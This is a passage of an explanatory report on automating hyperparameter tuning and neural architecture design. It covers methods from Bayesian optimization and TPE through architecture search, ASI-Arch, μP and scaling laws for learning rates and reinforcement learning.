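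People also contributed insights that the optimizer could not. One formula set how much weight AlphaGo gave to its value network, which judges a position directly, and how much to quick simulated games. Two numbers in the formula were so strongly correlated that they were hard to tune together. The developers noticed from a plot that the good combinations all gave nearly the same balance around move 150, so they rewrote the formula around that move, which removed the correlation. In later versions, the optimizer shifted more and more weight to the value network, and the developers eventually dropped the simulated games on that evidence.

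*Learning to Play* (2026) adds that Bayesian optimization also set the hyperparameters of AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go, used the same hyperparameters.

### Two other ways to learn from trials

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a variant of Bayesian optimization that searches for settings that successful trials have in common. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes the procedure. After some random trials, the algorithm puts the best ones, for example the top 15%, in one group and the rest in another. It then estimates a density for each group, l(λ) for the good one and g(λ) for the bad one, by placing a small bump over every value in the group and adding the bumps up. The algorithm draws candidates from the good density and runs the one with the highest ratio l(λ)/g(λ).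 If learning rates near 0.05 are common among the good trials and rare among the bad ones, the next trial will probably use a rate near 0.05.

This ratio ranks candidates by their probability of improvement. It would favour the safe candidate A in the example above, and TPE does tend to search close to past successes. Franceschi and colleagues note that TPE easily handles settings that exist only under certain conditions, but *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) finds Gaussian processes better when settings interact strongly, because TPE does not model the interactions.

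TPE has its own settings. On a standard test function, Watanabe found that one rule for the size of the good group led to the best region after about 100 trials, while another took about 500. Someone therefore has to tune these settings too. People can do this once on problems that take little compute and reuse the result, but it is another step that requires human work.

In each round, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of configurations from a bell-shaped distribution over the search space, tests them, and adjusts the distribution to make configurations like the best ones more likely. If two settings work well only when both are high or both are low, the distribution becomes long and narrow along the diagonal between those combinations. The trials within a round can run in parallel. *Dark Quest II* (2026), a cosmology project, used CMA-ES to tune a neural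 network that predicts how matter clusters in the universe, because the settings interacted strongly, the scores were noisy and the project needed parallel trials.

*CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) compared these methods at tuning 19 hyperparameters of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each method ran about 1,000 half-hour trials on 30 graphics processors, which takes 17 hours. TPE was ahead at first, and CMA-ES overtook it after about 200 trials. Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes did poorly, and after 100 trials it took half an hour to propose the next 30. In a separate test with five-minute trials run one after another, it did no better than random sampling. The study shows that the best method depends on how many trials are run, but it covers only one main task, and Loshchilov and Hutter call it a toy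 example.

### Stopping trials early and changing settings during a run

All of these methods run every trial to the end. Hyperband, published in 2017, saves computing time by stopping most trials early. Suppose a full trial takes 81 minutes. The algorithm starts 81 random configurations, trains each for one minute and keeps the best third. It trains the remaining 27 to a total of three minutes each, keeps the best nine, and continues in this way until one configuration has trained for the full 81 minutes. Each of the five rounds uses at most 81 minutes of computing, so the total is at most 405 minutes, compared with 6,561 for running every trial in full.

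Early scores can mislead. A low learning rate may look bad after one minute of training but turn out best after 81. Hyperband therefore repeats the procedure several times, sometimes with many configurations and very short first rounds, and sometimes with few configurations and longer first rounds. This limits the harm from misleading early scores but saves less training time.

Population-based training, also from 2017, changes hyperparameters during training. It trains a group of models in parallel and compares them at intervals. It replaces the parameters and hyperparameters of a model that is doing badly with those of one that is doing well, changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, and continues training. The result is a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls during training, which a search over fixed values would miss. An outer loop still chooses the hyperparameters, but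 it no longer has to wait for training to finish. Because the method favors quick gains, it can discard hyperparameters that would have given better results later.

### The 2020 black-box optimization challenge

The most systematic comparison of tuning algorithms was a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Sixty-five teams submitted programs to tune standard models, such as decision trees and small neural networks, on data the teams had never seen and without human intervention. Each program got 128 trials per problem, in 16 batches of eight. For the final ranking, the organizers ran every program 30 times on each of 60 problems, then repeated the runs 100 times for the top 20 to rule out luck.

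They scaled the scores so that a single random guess gets 0 on average and the best known configuration gets 100. They also worked out how many random trials would reach the same score:

| Program | Method | Score | Equivalent random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (winner) | Bayesian optimization with several acquisition functions | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| NVIDIA (second) | half TuRBO, half Scikit-Optimize | 92.9 | 12,089 |
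| TuRBO, default settings | Bayesian optimization within promising regions | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Hyperopt, default settings | TPE | 82.4 | 477 |
| pycma, default settings | CMA-ES | 78.7 | 220 |
| Random search | random draws | 75.8 | 128 |

Random search needed about 121 times as many trials as the winner to reach the same score. Sixty-one of the 65 teams beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a surrogate model. This is good evidence that a program can replace much of the guesswork in choosing numerical settings.

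CMA-ES did badly here but well in the test by Loshchilov and Hutter, probably because of the number of trials. Turner and colleagues note that evolutionary methods generally need thousands of trials to be competitive. Combining methods was a safer choice. NVIDIA's program took half of its suggestions from each of two existing programs and clearly beat both, apparently because one made progress on problems where the other got stuck. The top 10 all combined methods in some way, and a later review, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), also concludes that portfolios tended to outperform single optimizers.

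In the main contest, the organizers replaced the names of the settings with labels such as P1 and P2. Afterwards they reran all the programs with the real names visible. Some programs then started with values that had worked for settings of the same name on other problems, and several improved greatly. This simple lookup provided a useful form of analogy, one of the human abilities the argument about tuning relies on.

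Researchers rarely used such tools at the time. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers tuned hyperparameters for at least 80% of the papers at two major conferences in 2019 and 2020, but used anything more advanced than manual, grid or random search for only 6% to 7%. The popularity of manual tuning was therefore weak evidence that tuning needed a human.

### The same algorithms on a language model in 2026

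The problems in the 2020 challenge were much simpler than training a language model and took much less compute. In 2026, Ferreira and colleagues ran a closer test, using old algorithms on a modern task, the training of their 50-million-parameter model. On average over three runs, TPE lowered bits per byte from about 0.991 to 0.9768, CMA-ES to 0.9785 and random search to 0.9873. With the same training time, TPE improved the score by nearly four times as much as random search.

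The researchers saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials. They also divided the range of each of the 13 numerical settings into five parts, which makes about 1.2 billion cells. Each method's successful trials fell into between 29 and 805 of those cells, so the best methods made most of their progress while sampling less than a millionth of the space. A combination of CMA-ES and a language model, tested later in the same study, did somewhat better with the same settings, so the earlier methods had not found the best configuration.

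The study covers only one task, with three runs per method. Ferreira and colleagues did not test Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes, and they left out Hyperband to see how well each algorithm learns from full trials. Still, the results make it hard to argue that tuning the numerical settings of a small language model requires general intelligence.

### Noise, crashes and the price of a trial

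A noisy score can mislead a search. With 50 games per trial, the standard error of AlphaGo's win rate was about seven percentage points. If 300 configurations were all exactly as good as the baseline, the highest-scoring one would probably win about 70% of its games by chance. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the configuration that the surrogate model, which pools the results of similar trials, predicted would do best, instead of the one with the best single result.

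A search algorithm can learn from crashed trials if they are scored in a form it can use. Ferreira and colleagues gave every trial that ran out of memory a score of 100, about a hundred times worse than a normal result. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid the settings that caused these crashes, with failure rates of 11% and 16%, compared with 56% for random search. Both methods use the ranking of trials rather than the scores themselves, so the size of the penalty hardly affects them. A Gaussian process does use the scores, and a few values of 100 among values near 1 can distort its predictions badly. If a trial crashes for a reason unrelated to its hyperparameters, such as a hardware fault, any of these algorithms may learn to avoid good settings.

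The time and computing that each trial needs are a more serious limit. Run one after another, 300 five-minute trials take 25 hours, while 300 one-month trials would take 25 years. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but it would still use the computing of 300 full training runs, and the algorithm would have fewer results to base each choice on. For large models, these methods are practical only if early stopping works or if small runs predict the right settings for large ones.

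### What people supply before the search begins

Every algorithm in these tests received a list of settings, a range for each and a score to improve. The 2020 challenge also specified the scale on which to search each setting, which helps more than it may appear to. If a program draws the learning rate for the small language model's weight matrices uniformly from its range of 0.005 to 0.2, only 18% of the trials use a rate below the default of 0.04. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to each doubling, 56% do. Turner and colleagues gave random search such scales too, so even their weakest baseline included some human knowledge.

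Searching a wider space reduces the need for human judgement but takes more trials. When Bergstra and Bengio added image preprocessing options to the seven settings they were tuning, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the earlier grid search consistently, because many of the new options made the models worse. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than it had in the narrower space.

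## Experiments in automated design of neural networks

The programs in the last section mostly tuned numerical settings, while neural architecture search (NAS) also tries to automate structural choices. If simple programs could find good structures by themselves, the argument that tuning requires general intelligence would be much weaker. Early results suggested that they could, but later control experiments indicated that much of the success was due to the people who had set up the searches.

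### The three parts of an architecture search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats neural architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimization, with a search space, a search strategy and a method of evaluating candidates.

Researchers usually automate only the design of one small block, called a cell, and decide themselves how to stack copies of it into a network. In a standard search space for cells that process text, a cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from either the cell's input or one earlier node, and applies one of four simple functions. That allows 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, different cells.

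The search strategy decides which designs to try. Researchers have mainly used three:

- **Reinforcement learning.** A small network, the controller, writes out a design as a sequence of choices. The program trains that design, and its accuracy on held-out data becomes the controller's reward. If the accuracy is above the recent average, an update makes the controller more likely to repeat those choices. If it is below, the update makes them less likely.
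- **Evolution.** The program keeps a population of designs, makes random changes to some of them, such as swapping one operation for another, and keeps the versions that score well.
- **Differentiable search.** The program runs all the candidate operations for each connection at once and mixes their outputs using adjustable weights. These weights can change by small amounts, so gradient descent can tune them, and the program finally keeps the operation with the largest weight. This gives the outer loop a gradient, which it usually lacks.

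Evaluation takes most of the compute. Training every candidate in full gives the most reliable scores, but a program can use less compute by stopping training early or letting candidates share parameters.

### Zoph and Le's search on 800 processors

The modern wave of research began at Google with Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They trained a controller to design networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The controller chose the size and number of the filters in each layer and the connections between layers. It tried 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The search took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), or 21 to 28 days according to a table in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019). These estimates imply a total of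 11,200 to 22,400 processor-days, or 31 to 61 years on one processor.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network and 3.46% for the best hand-designed one. However, people had helped at several points. The controller's own design, with pooling layers (which shrink the image) at two positions that Zoph and Le had chosen, had an error rate of 4.47%. They lowered this to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also run a small grid search over the learning rate and other training settings. In an earlier version of the search, letting the controller make one more kind of choice per layer raised the error from 5.50% to 6.01%, because the larger space was harder to search.

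Zoph and Le also searched for a cell for a language model, trying 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. The model with the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard collection of English text, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The controller clearly beat random search here.

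The cell found by search lost its lead to an older design that was trained better. A table by Li and Talwalkar includes a model built on the LSTM, a cell that dates from 1997. That model reached 57.3 with a training method that randomly drops connections, and automatic hyperparameter tuning lowered that to 56.3. The new cell might also have improved with the same training method and tuning.

### The fall in cost

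Two other early searches were NASNet, which used reinforcement learning and took 2,000 processor-days, and AmoebaNet, which used evolution and took 3,150. In 2018 ENAS, a reinforcement-learning search, cut this to about half a processor-day by sharing parameters. It put all candidate designs inside one large network, so that a new candidate could use parameters already trained as part of others. DARTS, the best-known differentiable search, also shares parameters and took about five processor-days. In 2019, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reported a search that took less than four hours on one processor and found a network with 2.82% error.

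This kind of progress could make the weak form of the argument false. NASNet's network had an error rate of 2.65% and DARTS's 2.76%, so a 400-fold cut in computing barely affected the result. Most of the saving came from using less computing on each trial, and the search program did not need to be more intelligent. On CIFAR-10, Li and Talwalkar estimate that each design takes four hours with full training and 0.8 minutes with shared parameters, about 300 times less.

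Scores from shorter training runs are less reliable. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, it produced four designs, and the one that was best after 100 passes through the training data was the worst after 600.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from basic operations

These searches all assembled parts that people had invented, and people also supplied the algorithm that trained the resulting networks. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) removed most of this human input. Its search started with empty programs and built them up from basic mathematical operations, changing them at random and periodically selecting those that did best on a set of tasks.

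The search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent when it ran on data labelled by other neural networks with random parameters. The researchers then had it improve an existing algorithm for particular tasks. When a task required protection against overfitting, the search added something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It added a learning rate that falls over time when a task required faster learning.

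The search found these techniques without diagnosis, analogy or theory, which is further evidence against the strong form. It is weaker evidence against the view of Byrnes, who doubted that automated search could invent a learning algorithm when each run takes weeks. The AutoML-Zero tasks were small, some as simple as telling apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images. People also already knew the techniques in these examples, so they don't show whether such a search could go beyond human designs on a large system.

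### Random search as a baseline

A search strategy is useful only if it beats picking designs at random, and early papers hardly tested this. The ENAS paper compared its method with a single random design, and the DARTS paper with 8 random designs for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search with a budget similar to that of DARTS. One stopped training weak designs early, as Hyperband does, which let it try more than 300 designs for text and more than 700 for images. The other shared parameters across designs.

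| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Processor-days | Text perplexity | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% | 0.5 | 56.3 | 0.5 |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78% | 10 | 55.9 | 2 |
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search, shared parameters | 2.85% | 9.7 | 55.5 | 1.25 |

The ENAS times cover a single search and exclude the later work of choosing among designs, and the ENAS image score is for the best network rather than an average. Even so, random search with shared parameters did best on text and nearly as well as DARTS on images. The exact order means little, because repeating the winning text search with new random seeds gave a score of 56.5, which would rank last in the table.

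The random searches had human help too. Li and Talwalkar adjusted the length of training, the size of the shared network and a few other settings of the image search, which lowered its average error in preliminary trials from 3.45% to 3.03%. They also found that none of 12 recent papers at major conferences came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

### How much the search space and the training recipe contributed

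If random designs do almost as well as designs from an elaborate search, the space must contain mostly good designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested this with eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination, they trained eight designs that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same space, using the same training recipe for both. They then calculated the relative improvement,

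RI = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random,

where each A is an average accuracy. The results ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the search did worse than the average random design, and only one method came out ahead on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues then fully trained 214 random designs from the search space that DARTS and many other methods use. All of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately inferior set lowered the scores by only 0.18 percentage points. The hand-designed arrangement of the cells apparently accounted for most of the accuracy.

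The designs differ so little that chance strongly affects their ranking. When the researchers trained 32 designs twice, changing only the random seed, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.48, meaning they agreed on the order of about 74% of pairs. Changing the number of cells moved some designs up to 18 places, which matters for the many methods that search with small networks and then build a larger one from the winning cell.

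The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search method did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs with both a plain recipe and a full one, which added longer training, wider networks and various ways of altering the images. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the recipes, while the best search method had gained only 0.69 points over random designs on the same dataset. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the best published result. A program had learned one part of that recipe from data, a set of image alterations called AutoAugment, so people don't deserve all the credit for the improvement.

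A successful architecture search is weak evidence that a program can design a network, because people had invented the cell structure, chosen the operations and refined the training recipe before the search began. A program that then improves accuracy by half a percentage point has automated only a small part of the design.

However, the results don't show that search programs are bad at structural choices. In a space where the average design scores 97.03% and the best of 214 scores 97.56%, no strategy can beat random choice by much. The algorithms in the 2020 tuning challenge beat random search by a wide margin on problems where the choice of settings mattered more. The narrow range of scores also explains the failures of architecture search more simply than the no-free-lunch theorems do.

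Yang and colleagues recommend more varied search spaces that contain both good and bad designs, because searching a narrow space can only produce designs close to what experts already know. Searching a wider space takes more trials, unless the program has some way to predict which designs are promising. Language models can make such predictions, and they can write a design directly as code instead of choosing from a fixed list.

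### NNGPT

*NNGPT* (Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at the University of Würzburg. Language models with up to about 7 billion parameters write the code for image-processing networks and suggest hyperparameters. The system then trains the networks and uses the results to train the language models further. It has produced more than 5,000 working networks on modest hardware, using one 24-gigabyte graphics processor at a time.

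Kochnev and colleagues claim in their abstract that predicting hyperparameters in one attempt matches search-based methods, but their evidence is thin. They compared three language models with Optuna, a tuning program that uses TPE, by measuring the typical error of the trained networks. On their own collection of networks, the error was 0.636 for Optuna and 0.603, 0.649 and 0.652 for the language models. The best language model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.543 to 0.663, so its lead over Optuna could be chance. The comparison also appears to average over all of Optuna's 20,000 or more trials, including poor early ones, although anyone using Optuna would keep only the best configuration.

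Another part of the system predicts a network's final accuracy from its code and its first two passes through the data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the real results across all datasets, but about zero on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The predictor probably learned to recognize easy datasets more than good networks, but a search depends on recognizing good networks.

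The reinforcement-learning part also failed on CIFAR-100. After one pass through the data, its networks averaged 1.6% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing and 4.6% for a family of older networks. Kochnev and colleagues call this test diagnostic because it was small. They describe the whole system as self-improving. It does retrain its own language models, but the networks it designs classify images and could not replace those models.

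### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch came closer to designing parts for a language model. Its first paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, announced 106 new designs and compared them to Move 37, an AlphaGo move that had surprised human experts. A revised version with a more sober title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 105 designs and gives the details.

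The system worked on linear attention. In standard attention, the computing needed grows with the square of the length of the text, while in linear attention it grows only in proportion to the length. The loop had four steps:

1. A language model read summaries of earlier experiments and relevant notes from about 100 research papers, then proposed a design and wrote the code.
2. Other checks rejected proposals that were too similar to earlier ones or contained obvious errors.
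3. The system trained a version with 20 million parameters, and a language model repaired the code if it crashed.
4. A language model analysed the results and stored its conclusions for later rounds.

Each design received a score of

⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J],

where the first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention, and σ keeps a large gain on either one from dominating. J is a grade from a language model for such qualities as novelty and simplicity.

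Of the 1,773 designs the system tried, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The researchers trained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what the paper calls state-of-the-art results at that size. They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 processor-hours, or 833 processor-days, much less than Zoph and Le's search.

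The best of the five scored 52.01% on average over 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor. All five averaged 51.60%. Their average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and 0.29 on new ones, so part of the improvement did not carry over. The new designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. With the same computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, which might have narrowed the gap.

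In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the leading designs continued to improve in training loss and test scores late in the search. This is better evidence of progress than the result they emphasize, that the number of successful designs grew linearly with the number of experiments. A system that beat a fixed baseline at a constant rate would produce the same linear growth without getting any better.

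The paper's own analysis casts doubt on its claim that the system worked "without human architectural intuition". A language model traced 51.7% of the design ideas to the human research papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. For the 105 successful designs, it traced only 6.6% of the ideas to original thinking. The best designs mostly recombined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions, which is still useful work and something human researchers often do too.

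People also chose the type of attention, the baseline, the tests and the scoring formula. They foresaw ways a design could get a good score without being better. For example, the system automatically discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below the baseline, because the network probably had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The framework also made a large difference. With the same language model and 120 attempts, ASI-Arch produced valid designs 37.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary program. Random combinations of the same gates and convolutions would be a useful further control, following Li and Talwalkar.

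In the forum post *ASI-ARCH*, one critic called the original paper's tone "pure hype" and did not expect the system to write a better version of itself, but still considered it a powerful tool that would let a small team test far more ideas. This seems a fair reading of the numbers. ASI-Arch made structural choices that nobody had listed in advance, which earlier architecture searches could not do. But its language models already had broad knowledge, so it is poor evidence that a narrow program could do the same.

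### Search-designed parts in current models

Some recent production models use new forms of attention. According to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, and AI21's Jamba combines it with Mamba layers. Human researchers designed both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba.

In 2017, researchers at Google ran an automated search for activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. They named the best one Swish. Many open language models now use a version of it, but credit is hard to assign because other researchers had already proposed essentially the same function by hand. It is unclear whether automated search has supplied any larger part of a current frontier model, because the developers of closed models publish little about their architectures.

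## Predicting the settings of large training runs from small ones

The search methods described so far need hundreds or thousands of trials, but developers can usually afford only one full-size run of a large language model. They have to predict its settings from smaller runs, and copying a small model's settings unchanged often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tuned a translation model at a quarter of its width and used the best settings to train the full-size version. Training diverged, meaning the error grew out of control.

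Two methods do better. One adjusts each layer to the network's width, so the best settings barely change as the network grows. The other fits a formula to many small runs and extrapolates it to large ones.

### A learning-rate rule for wider networks

The width of a network is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. At each update, the optimizer Adam moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, almost regardless of its gradient's size. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. An update changes all n weights in directions that suit the current inputs, so their effects on the output mostly add up instead of cancelling out. The unit's output therefore changes in proportion to n times the learning rate. In a network 32 times as wide, the same learning rate changes the output 32 times as much, which can make training unstable.

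Maximal update parametrization (μP) compensates for this. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is

η = η₀ × n₀ / n,

where η₀ is the best learning rate at a small width n₀, and η is the rate to use at width n. If tuning at width 256 gives a rate of 0.01, the rate at width 8,192 is 0.01 × 256 / 8,192, or about 0.0003. Width times learning rate is 2.56 in both cases.

The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, follows a different rule and keeps the same learning rate at every width. Lowering the rate everywhere would stabilize a wide network but leave its embeddings almost untrained. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) examined 16 variants and attributed μP's success mainly to this layer's higher rate.

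The best-known test of μP used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers ran a random search on a proxy with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, then used the best settings to train the large model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size.

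Some of the improvement may not have come from the tuning, because the two models also differed in other ways. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the new model kept diverging until the researchers trained it at a higher numerical precision than the rerun.

*Tensor Programs V* also reports that some settings, including weight decay and dropout, do not transfer because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The theory covered transfer to wider networks, but transfer to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training had only experimental support.

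### A rule that outlived its explanation

Later work showed that μP works for a different reason than its inventors gave. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained language models at several widths and measured whether the small changes to the weights add up as the theory assumes. The changes added up this way only briefly, at the start of training.

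After that, weight decay was what made learning rates transfer from small models to large ones. In the usual software, each update shrinks the weights by the learning rate times a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.1, the weights shrink by 0.1% per update. If μP then divides the learning rate by 32, the shrinkage falls to about 0.003%. Earlier researchers had found that learning rates transfer well only if the coefficient rises by the same factor, to 3.2, which keeps the shrinkage at 0.1%. But the size of the updates relative to the weights eventually depends only on the product of the learning rate and the coefficient, so raising the coefficient gradually cancels the reduction that μP prescribes.

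Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts as a warm-up, keeping the first updates of a wide network small. They were able to largely replace it with a stronger explicit warm-up. μP has been useful in practice. Many openly documented language models use a version of it, and Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4 that may be similar.

The theory is still incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) presents the first proof that the best learning rate stabilizes as networks widen, but the proof covers only linear networks trained with plain gradient descent.

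### Fitting formulas to thousands of runs

The second method needs no theory of why the best settings change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models with different sizes, amounts of data, learning rates and batch sizes. This took nearly a million hours on H800 graphics processors, or about 114 years on a single one. They took the best learning rate η and batch size B for each combination of model size and data, and fitted straight lines to the logarithms. The result, called Step Law, is

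η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 × D^(0.571),

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer, D is the number of training tokens, and B is also in tokens. Larger models need lower learning rates, while more data calls for larger batches and, according to this law, higher learning rates.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. The researchers had kept this case out of the fit. They trained 120 models of this size with different settings, and Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest. Settings from earlier OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek formulas gave losses 0.9% to 1% above the lowest. The extrapolation was short, though, since the next-largest model in the study had 540 million parameters.

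Predictions like this can be useful without being exact, because the loss is nearly flat around the best settings. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate is roughly a parabola, so halving the error in the logarithm cuts the extra loss to about a quarter.

Step Law also worked when Li and colleagues changed the shape of the network or raised the share of code in the data to 57%. The settings it predicted for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gave a loss within 0.5% of the best.

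### Where the formulas disagree

Later studies are more cautious about extrapolating further. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters if researchers tune them rigorously, but warns that extrapolation needs care. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best learning rate for large models and datasets is higher than a straight line fitted to the small runs on logarithmic axes predicts.

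Zhou and colleagues compared a fitted formula with an extended version of μP on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula did better at both sizes. After a final phase of training, the 4-billion-parameter model tuned with the formula answered 43.51% of the questions in an English exam benchmark correctly, compared with 42.23% for the μP version. They attribute this to a component of current networks called QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors used in attention and, they argue, already prevents much of the instability that μP was meant to fix. When they left QK-Norm out, the instability came back. They also tried separate learning rates for different parts of the network, including the embeddings, and gained almost nothing.

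When the data doubles, the best learning rate falls by about 22% in Zhou and colleagues' formula but rises by about 24% in Step Law. The formulas differ partly because Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, while Step Law increases it with the data. If a developer trained on 100 times as much data with a fixed batch size but adjusted the learning rate using Step Law, the learning rate would be about 20 times too high according to Zhou and colleagues' formula.

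Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, tried to settle the matter mathematically by taking a known upper bound on how far training can remain from a solution and working out which settings minimize that bound. With a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data, and it falls more slowly if the batch size grows at its own best rate. Yet in two of the four published laws they compare, including Step Law, the best learning rate rises as data increases. Certain ways of increasing the batch size can produce such a rise, but Shulgin and colleagues leave open how much of the conflict this explains.

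### Data mixtures

Small runs can also help developers choose a data mixture. *Olmix* (2026) trained small proxy models on many mixtures and compared the resulting ranking of the mixtures with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models. Proxies with more than 15 million parameters gave nearly the same order, but those with 1 million were unreliable, with a rank correlation of 0.73. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicts the loss itself from the quality of the data and how often it is repeated. On mixtures and model sizes not used in the fit, up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%.

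These successes may not carry over when other hyperparameters or the model's size change. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that proxy studies usually train on every data mixture with identical hyperparameters. A mixture can then lose simply because the learning rate didn't suit it, even though developers would tune the learning rate for the final model. The paper also cites a proof that the ideal balance between factual and general web text can shift considerably between a small model and a large one.

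*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) concludes more generally that only larger runs can show whether the results of proxy runs hold for larger models. Successful predictions up to 7 billion parameters are therefore encouraging for a model 100 times larger, but they don't guarantee that the method will still work.

### Training in several stages

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a way to predict the best learning rate for fine-tuning a model. Each trial trains only the last few blocks of layers in the real model, rather than a smaller model. The output of the earlier blocks is stored so that the computer need not recalculate it for every trial. A scaling rule then converts the best learning rate from these trials into one for training the whole model. The method worked in tests of supervised fine-tuning and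 preference optimization on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. However, it finds a setting for one stage at a time, starting from a given model, and a prediction for one stage may not hold once the stages before it change.

Reinforcement learning depends especially strongly on the earlier training stages. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same models with different preparation. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned version gave the target answer 42.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, while the original model and a version with different fine-tuning never gave it. After reinforcement learning, the first version always gave it and the other two still never did. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an answer that the model never produces. For those two versions, searching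 for a better learning rate for reinforcement learning would probably have wasted compute, because the problem came from the stage before.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's loss after pretraining predicts its initial reward in reinforcement learning well. The loss predicts the later rate of improvement much less reliably, perhaps because of differences in the optimizer, the data or the reward model. Developers need to know this rate to decide how to divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

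### Reinforcement learning at larger scale

The largest published study of prediction in reinforcement learning is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The researchers describe the success rate R on unseen problems after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve,

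R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

An invented example shows why small runs can mislead. Two recipes start at 20% and have a B of 2. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 2,000 hours to make half its gain. The first recipe leads 35% to 28% after 1,000 hours but trails 49% to 56% after 6,000 hours.

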